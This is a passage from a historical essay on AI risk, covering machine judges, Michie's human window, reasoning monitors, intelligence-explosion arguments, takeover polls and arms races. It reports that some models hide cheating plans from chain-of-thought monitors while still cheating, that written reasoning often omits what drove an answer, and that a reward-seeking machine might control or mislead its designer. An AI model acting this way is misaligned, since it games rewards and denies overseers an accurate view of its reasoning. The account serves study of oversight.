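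Weizenbaum's example of paternity persuaded McCarthy to withdraw his claim that science was the main source of knowledge. He replaced it with the claim that science was the main *reliable* source of *general* knowledge, but admitted that this did not satisfy him either. He still defended the Defense Department, because he thought the country had suffered from the estrangement between scientists and the military. That dispute had more to do with another concern of Weizenbaum's book, the misuse of machines that work well. Weizenbaum expected governments to use automatic speech recognition to listen in on conversations. Lederberg agreed that it might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but pointed out that it might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

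### Gregory's machine judge

Weizenbaum's book criticised McCarthy for suggesting that judges know nothing that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by this in his review of the book, provided that "tell" meant "eventually tell". The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh with Michie and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had already considered a machine judge in a 1971 paper. According to Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Gregory concluded that nobody could settle the matter by counting outcomes, because the questions were moral.

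An invented example shows what counting leaves open. In 1,000 trials, a human judge convicts 20 innocent people and acquits 80 guilty ones. A machine convicts 40 innocent people and acquits 20 guilty ones. The machine makes 60 mistakes and the human judge 100, but the machine sends twice as many innocent people to prison. If a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the two totals are:

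human judge: 20*k* + 80  machine: 40*k* + 20

The machine does better only if *k* is less than 3. English lawyers have traditionally put *k* at about 10, and at that value the human judge does better, with 280 against the machine's 420. Nobody can work out *k* from trial records, so somebody has to choose it on moral grounds.

McCarthy could answer that once people have chosen a value, they can tell it to a computer. Gregory thought the most important questions concerned the ethics of *responsibility*, and these remain even if everyone agrees on *k* and the machine has the lower total. A man convicted by a judge can ask for her reasons, and a higher court can overrule her. If a machine convicts him, he can blame the legislature that installed it, but no member of the legislature has looked at his case. Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagree about whether that matters more than a lower rate of error,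 and an experiment cannot settle their disagreement.

### Michie and the human window

Gregory also proposed that machine intelligence should be substantially different from the human kind, to spare society its worst effects. Michie wanted machines to reason in a way that people could follow. He rejected Weizenbaum's conclusions, and Powell quotes him as reacting against "Weizenbaum's demagogy" in the name of reason and technology, which he thought were good on balance. But he shared the worry about incomprehensible programs, which had come up at the 1972 Serbelloni meeting he organised. Later that year he recommended auditing programs and writing other programs to teach people how to use them.

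Michie's fuller remedy, developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, depends on a trade-off between memory and calculation. A program can store an answer in advance or work it out when someone asks, and computers can do either on an enormous scale. People remember far less than a computer can store and calculate far more slowly, so they can follow a method only if it requires moderate amounts of memory and calculation. Michie called this range the "human window".

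Chess supplied an example of a program outside it. When one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook, the queen's side can normally win, and masters thought they knew how. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out the whole ending. The usual method runs backwards from the end of the game:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces, with each side to move. Leaving out mirror images, there are fewer than two million for each side.
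2. It marks the positions in which the queen's side has already won, by checkmate or by safely capturing the rook.
3. It finds every position from which the queen's side can move to a marked position, and marks that too.
4. It finds every position in which *all* the moves open to the rook's side lead to marked positions, and marks those.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until it finds nothing new, and records how many moves each win takes.

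The finished table contains a perfect move for every position. The longest wins take 31 moves. The rook's side chooses whichever move delays defeat longest.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, bet $100 that he could beat the table from one of those longest positions. He had 50 moves under the rules of chess, 19 more than he needed, but he failed. The program defended in ways that looked wrong to him, such as moving the rook far away from its own king, where textbooks said it would be lost. Browne studied the ending, then tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

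The table could not have helped him much, since it holds only moves and numbers. Searching ahead would not have produced a better explanation. If the queen's side has about 20 moves available at each turn and the rook's side about 10, the next 31 moves can go in 200<sup>31</sup>, or more than 10<sup>71</sup>, ways. The table stores too much to fall inside the window, and the search calculates too much. A chess master works between these extremes, using a stock of familiar patterns and looking a few moves ahead, and Michie wanted programs to do the same.

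Browne lost only his first bet, but a supervisor would be uncomfortable in his position. He could not have told a brilliant move from a mistake, and he would have had no way to notice if a fault had corrupted a few entries in the table.

In 1983 Michie and the chess master Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission on what they called the mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. An operator can run into trouble when a system describes a situation in terms that don't match his own. Even a simple system can cause this problem. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed. But the designers had made the light show only whether the signal to close the valve had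 been sent, not whether the valve had actually closed.

Limiting programs to rules that people can follow has drawbacks. Such a program may play worse than one that looks up its moves in a table, and its owner may prefer the stronger player. Explanations also take time, and Tebbutt praised Michie's idea on the condition that the machines be allowed enough time to give them. An officer with five minutes could not have worked through a carrier group's 20,000 rules.

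A program may also print an explanation that nobody can use. In 1988 Michie set out three standards for programs that learn. A program meets the weak standard if it improves with experience, and the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better on their own. Samuel's checkers program met the weak standard, and its printed weights went some way towards meeting the strong one. The ultra-strong standard is by far the most useful to a supervisor, because anyone can check whether a program meets it by testing the people afterwards.

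### Reading a language model's reasoning

Today's language models fall outside the human window for a reason Weizenbaum did not foresee. They become obscure through training rather than through programmers' patches. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, and no person decides what any particular one should be. Engineers know exactly how the model multiplies these numbers together, but not why it gave a particular answer. The University of St Andrews makes the same distinction about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, saying that people knew how it worked but not why it made a given move.

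Interpretability research tries to find such reasons by examining what happens inside the model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was clear and arithmetically correct, but it was not how the model had done the sum. MYCIN could not make this mistake, because the rules it listed were the ones it had used.

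Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This is close to what Buchanan and Michie asked for, if the text reflects the reasoning behind the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether it does by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

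Training can also make the text less revealing. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a monitor could catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading the plans it wrote. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it sometimes stopped writing them down but kept cheating. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, was harder to monitor. A company can still test what such a model does and study its internal workings, but it has lost some of the evidence that is easiest for people to read, and this loss matters most for the models that most need supervision.

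Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from machines that give no explanations. In research with Google DeepMind published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero, a chess program that had taught itself to play, for concepts that did not appear in human games. They chose positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them to four top grandmasters together with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Browne had to find such concepts by himself. Four people are too few to prove much, but this is the sort of result that Michie's third standard requires.

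### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In some American courts, judges see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Powell lists such tools among the developments that AI researchers foresaw in the 1970s. Eric Loomis brought the best-known legal challenge. He had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison, mentioning that a program called COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The company that sold COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had weighed his answers.

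Loomis's two main complaints were that he could not check the score and that it was based on how groups of people behave, when he was entitled to a sentence based on what he had done. These complaints match Weizenbaum's two arguments fairly well. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that each score must come with written warnings about its limits.

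The first complaint has a technical answer. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions predicted new offences in Florida about as well as COMPAS. Both were right roughly two-thirds of the time. Such a formula would be well inside the human window, because a judge could work it out on paper and a defendant could check it.

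It would do nothing for the second complaint. A young man with several convictions would still get a high score because of what other young men with several convictions had done. McCarthy would presumably answer that judges also guess from their experience of other people, but less consistently and without publishing their formula. That is a fair point, and anyone who finds it decisive should prefer the better predictor. Weizenbaum would still want a person to make the decision and be responsible for it, and the Wisconsin court formally agreed with him. But the judge reads the score before sentencing, and nobody, perhaps not even the judge, can say how many of the six years are due to it.

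## Machines that improve themselves and take control

Weizenbaum and Michie worried about programs that people had written but could no longer understand. Other writers asked what would happen once machines began to design better machines, and whether people would still be in control.

Turing discussed the danger in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), given on the discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he suggested that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had imagined. In *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast on 15 May, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments",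 but he thought people would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* treats these remarks as satire, noting that Turing called the prospect "remote" and compared it to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. But in the script of the May talk, Turing went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer than the danger from pigs and rats. People no longer worried about the animals, he said, because they had lived with them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He called the danger from machines remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

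Turing's May broadcast was part of a series of talks by five speakers, who disagreed about whether a machine could do anything its programmer had not thought of. Jones (2004) compares their scripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, who had started the computer project at Manchester, pointed out that even a moderately long program could behave in ways its author could not predict. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to, but saw no reason to suppose that people know what they are doing when they give the orders. Wiener and Samuel argued over the same point nine years later.

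### Good's argument

Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. In a 1959 report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It has four steps:

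1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two and gives some reason to think the machine could improve on itself. If people managed to design it, a far better designer could probably find something they missed. But the fourth step is about speed, and the first three don't establish how long each new machine takes to design or how much better it is than the last.

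Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor. The table shows when later generations would be ready, in years from the start, if each design takes half as long as the one before, the same time, or 1.5 times as long.

| Generation | Half as long | Same time | 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 20 | 227 |

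In the first case the times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into that time. In the third case, the tenth generation takes more than two centuries to arrive. The machines in both cases could start out as equally good designers, but the results differ depending on whether their ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

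The improvements also have to stay large. If the first redesign makes the machine 50% more capable, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, it will never be more than about 2.4 times as capable as it was at the start.

Good assumed something like the first case, with large improvements each time. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he expected medicine and other pressing fields to make "giant strides every month". He defined "explosive" there as far faster than any science had developed before. The second case might also meet that definition. If each generation took two years and was twice as capable as the last, machines would be about 1,000 times as capable as the first one after 20 years. The third case would not meet the definition, and nothing in the 1965 argument rules that case out.

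### Early objections

B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

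Good explained why he expected such a bargain in the 1962 essay. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Good concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, but one like the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. The comparison is reasonable as far as Newton, whose brain was built from the same parts as everyone else's, but it doesn't show that further improvements would be equally cheap.

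Good considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large, and might become "mentally unbalanced". He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed. Human brains might have stopped growing for simpler reasons, such as the risk of making people top-heavy.

R. A. Fairthorne warned him privately that experiments on small artificial neural networks might be very misleading about large ones. In mechanical engineering, for example, a bridge twice as big in every dimension weighs eight times as much, but its supports are only four times as strong. Fairthorne was right that size would matter, but greater size turned out to help neural networks. Researchers in the 2010s and 2020s found that much larger networks could do things that small ones could not.

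One editor of the 1962 book added that even a very capable machine might take a long time to solve some scientific problems. Good would have had trouble answering this, because even an intelligent machine designing other machines would sometimes have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

He also considered the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. People could let it improve itself instead, for example by adding equipment. This answers the objection, but it also means the machine might gain a great deal of power simply by looking after its own interests.

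### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who had spent decades on the mathematics of learning from data, tried to calculate how fast the growth would be. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he assumed that researchers would first need a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. Some years later they would have a machine about as capable as a person in fields such as mathematics and computer science. They could then copy it by transferring its memory to another machine, which would cost very little compared with training a person.

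His model has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with today's human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled *x* every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives:

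d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, and each doubling of the community takes half as long as the one before, as in the first case in the table above. For any positive level of spending, *c* reaches infinity at a definite date.

If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy artificial researchers equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that the "infinity point" would then be 4.6 years away. It would be 11 years away with a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years away with a hundredth.

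To put dates on this, he guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 2036, provided someone had found the general theory in time. In an afterthought, he wrote that the hardware might cost three to ten times more. But he also thought he had overestimated how much was needed, since the parts of one large machine would cooperate much better than separate people do.

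Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. His own equations relied on computing getting steadily cheaper through technologies nobody had yet discovered. He still thought it very likely that the research community would become at least 100 times larger within those 11 years. It would then produce as much in a year as people had produced in the previous century, when they had to absorb relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers. He worried mainly that society would have no time to adjust, rather than that machines would seize power. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

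The model assumes that improving computers never becomes harder. Suppose instead that it does, and that the second equation becomes:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*<sup>*b*</sup>

When *c* is large, the community's growth is proportional to *c*<sup>2/(1+*b*)</sup>. It reaches infinity only if *b* is less than 1, so each doubling of *x* must take less than twice as much research as the one before.

Computer chips provide some evidence about *b*. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that is roughly 15% more research each time, or a *b* of about 0.2. So chips did become harder to improve, but much too slowly to prevent runaway growth in the model. A more serious problem is that the model includes only researchers and money. If every new generation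 of machines needs a chip factory that takes three years to build, the generations will arrive at least three years apart, however many artificial researchers there are.

### Intelligence and control

A machine could be far cleverer than people without controlling them. It might have no aims that conflict with theirs, or be able only to give advice. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

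This condition is hard to meet because people would have to make the machine docile before asking it how to restrain it. A machine that was not docile might give a false answer, and they might not be clever enough to notice. In 1959 Good had said that the important thing was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings, which was close to Wiener's advice about purposes later that year. But Good expected people to train the machine much as they train a child, by reward and punishment, and the rewards could leave out something important, as the score did in the invented war game.

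Good's 1965 essay opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. To estimate its value, he started from someone else's calculation that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested the machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might also make the human race redundant.

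Whether to build the machine therefore depends on the risk that people will destroy themselves without it and the risk that it will not be docile. If the first risk is 30%, a docile machine would remove it completely, and one that was not docile would be fatal, then building the machine is safer only if the second risk is below 30%. Good did not estimate either risk. By writing "early", he also assumed that people gain nothing by waiting, although waiting would give them more time to work out how to make the machine docile.

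Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

By 1998 he seems to have changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a book excerpt, James Barrat quotes a biographical statement that Good wrote that year when he received an award. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the statement aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's former assistant,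 Leslie Pendleton, who also remembered that Good had changed his mind. The evidence is thin but believable. Good's new view was compatible with all four steps, since he could still expect an explosion without expecting it to save anyone.

### Michie's poll

Others besides Good took the danger seriously. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) includes some results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The poll asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, when the research would produce significant industrial benefits, and when machine intelligence research and brain research would begin to help each other.

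Another question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were roughly divided between expecting a machine of human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Hardly any expected one sooner. Some must therefore have thought the risk of a takeover substantial even though they expected to be retired or dead before it arose.

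The poll gives only a rough idea of what researchers believed. Michie did not say who chose the 67 people, how many others had declined to take part, or how many skipped the question about takeover, and he may not have run the poll himself. If the 67 had been a random sample and all had answered, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. They were probably not a random sample, and they may have understood "substantial" and "negligible" differently. Still, the answers are good evidence that some specialists of the time took the possibility of a machine takeover seriously.

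### Forecasts and results

Good and the people Michie polled made their forecasts when other leading researchers expected quick success. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Firschein and colleagues were more cautious in a 1973 forecasting study, describing machines as "still remote" from human thought.

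| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Typed answers very hard to tell from a person's | About 2000 | Achieved in short tests in 2025 |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive progress led by machines | 1978 | Did not happen by then |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Did not happen by then |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Did not happen by then |
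| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence substantially solved | Within a generation | Did not happen by the 1990s |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human intelligence | 1992, 2022 or later | Not by 1992, and disputed since |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Research community at least 100 times larger | Around 2036 on his cost figures | Too early to judge |

All the predicted dates that can be checked were too early, but Turing's was off by only about 25 years. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Turing also said in 1952 that success would take a machine at least 100 years, but he was then discussing a test in which judges could ask anything they liked. A skilled judge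 with unlimited time is much harder to fool than one with only five minutes.

Good's dates were wrong partly because he overestimated how fast computers would become. He was sure that by 1980 large computers would run at a billion pulses a second. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. His description of the machine was much more accurate. He thought it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network with many parts working at once, would learn partly through reinforcement, and would need to be very good at ordinary language. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for connecting the artificial neurons, this is a fair description of the language models of the 2020s.

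### AI doing AI research

Good argued that machines would take over the work of designing machines, and that progress would then speed up. By 2026 there was evidence that machines were taking over this work, but much less evidence that progress was speeding up as a result.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The result also depends on what the company counts. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, but writing most of the code is evidently much easier than leading most of the research.

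Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Simple arithmetic shows why one might not expect a doubling yet. Suppose that a machine does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 26%, the factor is about 1.35, and the machine would have to do half the work to double the pace. At 90% the factor is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Steady growth in the machine's share could therefore have a modest effect for years and then a very large one. The pace did not double in 2026, which counts against the claim that an explosion had already begun but is weak evidence about what would happen at 90%.

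The last few percent may also be the hardest to hand over. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from work not yet published. In both case studies the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Two cases are too few to establish how good the agents are, but they suggest that human judgment was still necessary. As long as it is, the time people need to check each result limits how quickly one generation of machines can produce the next.

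## Competition between states and the decision to wait

When Good changed his mind about the ultraintelligent machine, he said that international competition made a takeover impossible to prevent. A government that believes a technology is dangerous may still hurry to develop it for fear that a rival will get there first. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of ideas about AI risk links the worry about a military race to *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones in which an American defense computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. In 1972 a group of AI researchers also listed competition among the dangers and then agreed to wait.

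### How a rival changes the choice

Suppose that countries A and B can both build a machine worth 100 points in total. If they go at the same pace, each gets 50. If one goes at full speed while the other slows down to work on safeguards, the faster country gets 90 and the slower one 10. But if either or both rush, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100 points, an average loss of 10 each. The table shows the average results.

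| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50 each | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 80, B gets 0 | 40 each |

State A does better by proceeding whatever state B does, and the same is true for B. So both proceed and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited. Without a rival, A would get 100 by waiting and only 90 by proceeding, so it would not take the risk.

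The choice changes if each country would lose 500 points in a disaster. Proceeding alone brings 40, less than the 50 each gets when both hold back, so neither wants to proceed first. But if B proceeds anyway, A gets 0 by joining in and −40 by holding back. Each country will therefore wait only if it trusts the other to wait, and inspections could help a great deal. They would help less in the first case, where each country gains by cheating even when it knows the other is waiting. The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If B thinks each country would lose only 100, it will proceed, and A will follow even though A believes the loss would be 500.

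An online essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, suggests that hostility between countries could increase risk-taking and errors of judgment. It adds that people may not want to publicize this argument too openly, in case doing so speeds up the race. That concern is reasonable, since an official who hears about a race may conclude only that his country should move faster. Fear of Japan had helped DARPA's director when he sought money for Strategic Computing.

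### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which owned the villa, supported it after almost two years of correspondence with him. Gregory's paper on the machine judge had helped to persuade the foundation, but Gregory did not attend. Powell reconstructed the meeting from Michie's papers and the foundation's.

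Most of the group worked in computing. Besides Michie and McCarthy, they were Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, from the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her with the other wives as "non-conferees", and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

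Green's outline lists these risks:

- People might lose their freedom by transferring decisions to machines.
- They might lose control of complex systems because they could not understand them.
- Automatic networks running cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies might become tyrannical as they got better at detection, persuasion and coercion.
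- Countries might enter a "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

The group also discussed how governments could monitor access to large databases to hinder megalomaniacs, and how researchers could develop programs that understood other programs. Powell reports no remedy for international competition. The members worked in the United States, Britain and Japan, so none of them could have spoken for the Soviet Union.

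At the end they signed a joint statement that computing and automation were already having "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences", but they recommended no action. They thought machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

### McCarthy's case for waiting

McCarthy had explained his position in a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972. (Powell places him at MIT, but by then he worked at Stanford and wrote from there.) He thought that people could probably write programs more intelligent than themselves in every way, and that this might take five years or 500. He also thought that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

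McCarthy still thought it unlikely that machines would seek freedom or power, since someone would have to deliberately program human motives into them. He made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways nobody understood. If such a system's goal was to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered the existing attempts at such systems too primitive to be dangerous.

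McCarthy therefore thought that policy on machines with human-level intelligence could wait. By the time people could build one, they would know much more about the results of different policies, and one of the first things they could do was ask the machine about them. Asking the machine has the same weakness as Good's hope for a docile machine, since McCarthy had just described a machine with a reason to mislead its makers.

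The rest of his case is stronger, because nobody in 1972 could have designed good safeguards for machines that nobody knew how to build. Powell points out that AI researchers later largely replaced the methods of that time with neural networks, and that some of the harms on Green's list came from these newer methods. If a government had required every program to list the rules behind its decisions, MYCIN could have complied, but a language model could not, because it has no such list.

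But some risks did not depend on how the machines would work. A government could have restricted access to its databases, and rival countries could have started talks, without knowing anything about neural networks. The statement also did not define a "significant degree" of development, so anyone who believed in 1980 or 2000 that the time had come had no test the group had agreed on. This omission was more serious because McCarthy's own range included five years, which would have left little time to negotiate.

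### Was "too early" an excuse?

Powell calls the claim that it was too early to speculate "disingenuous", because the group had just spent several days speculating. She argues that the researchers wanted to postpone action because of threats to their funding and their own confident forecasts about AI.

Her evidence about funding mainly concerns Michie. In April 1971 he described the planned meeting only in terms of threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By June 1972 the group also listed benefits, and the title had changed from the "social responsibility" of researchers to the "social implications" of their research. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill had been reviewing British AI research for the government. In his report, he singled out Michie's work for criticism and called for money to go to more practical projects.

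The timing fits Powell's explanation, but it does not show that Michie changed the agenda to protect his grant. He did more than anyone else in the group to keep the subject under discussion. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for the study. If Michie had wanted to end the discussion, he could have stopped raising the subject. Powell says that further research is needed to distinguish the motives of the individual members.

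Powell takes the phrase "too early to speculate" from the historian of AI Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to join the meeting. Powell shows that he did attend, which makes Boden's account a less reliable source for the phrase. McCarthy's letter is better evidence. In it he wrote that policy could wait and that the participants might waste one another's time, but the letter is full of speculation.

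### Wiener's refusal

After the war, a scientist at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with controlled missiles. Wiener refused without waiting for others to agree with him, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not always innocent, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He also thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would give Americans no protection. His claim about missiles was too sweeping, since SAGE later directed them against bombers.

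Wiener admitted that his protest was "*pro forma*", because the engineer could get the paper from the government with enough effort. Fenwick's column *Pure Science* (1947), in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honorable but of limited use. In terms of the table above, one scientist's refusal does not make his country hold back if someone else can supply the work. The United States had intercontinental missiles in service by 1959.

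The letter did give Wiener a public platform, and his refusal probably helped his later warnings more than it hindered missile development. He later described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity". According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the auto workers' union, in 1949 to warn that automation could cause large-scale unemployment.

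### Fredkin's exchange of gestures

Edward Fredkin, an MIT computer scientist who had started out on SAGE as an Air Force officer, tried to get the two sides to cooperate. In the summer of 1984 he discussed an AI conference with Guri Marchuk, a senior Soviet science official. Researchers from the West and the socialist countries would meet in Bratislava, Czechoslovakia, where an international AI laboratory with about 25 scientists had opened in 1982. They would hear scientific papers and discuss setting up an international centre for AI research.

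Fredkin made the meeting conditional on the Soviet Union making a positive move on human rights, such as letting a dissident computer scientist emigrate or resolving the case of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist it had sent into internal exile. He wrote to McCarthy and others that August to ask what it would take for them to come. He wanted each side to be able to answer the other's small steps with its own, which is a sensible way to build trust when neither side will wait unless the other does.

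In a letter preserved in the Reagan Library's *Fredkin Computer Exports to USSR*, Fredkin complained of an "after you Alfonse" problem, in which no one would go first. He asked the White House to approve the quick sale of 100 IBM personal computers to the Soviet Union, which he hoped would get him a serious hearing about Sakharov. He also argued that millions of such machines would destroy the state's control over printing. His company stood to profit from the sale, though he offered to give up the money. Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs at the White House, replied that no official could promise preferential treatment, but that such exports would probably get routine approval once new rules were in force.

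Sakharov returned from exile in December 1986, which historians usually attribute to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Fredkin's plan barely addressed competition in AI, because the research centre was only one topic for discussion and the bargain around it was about human rights and the danger of nuclear war.

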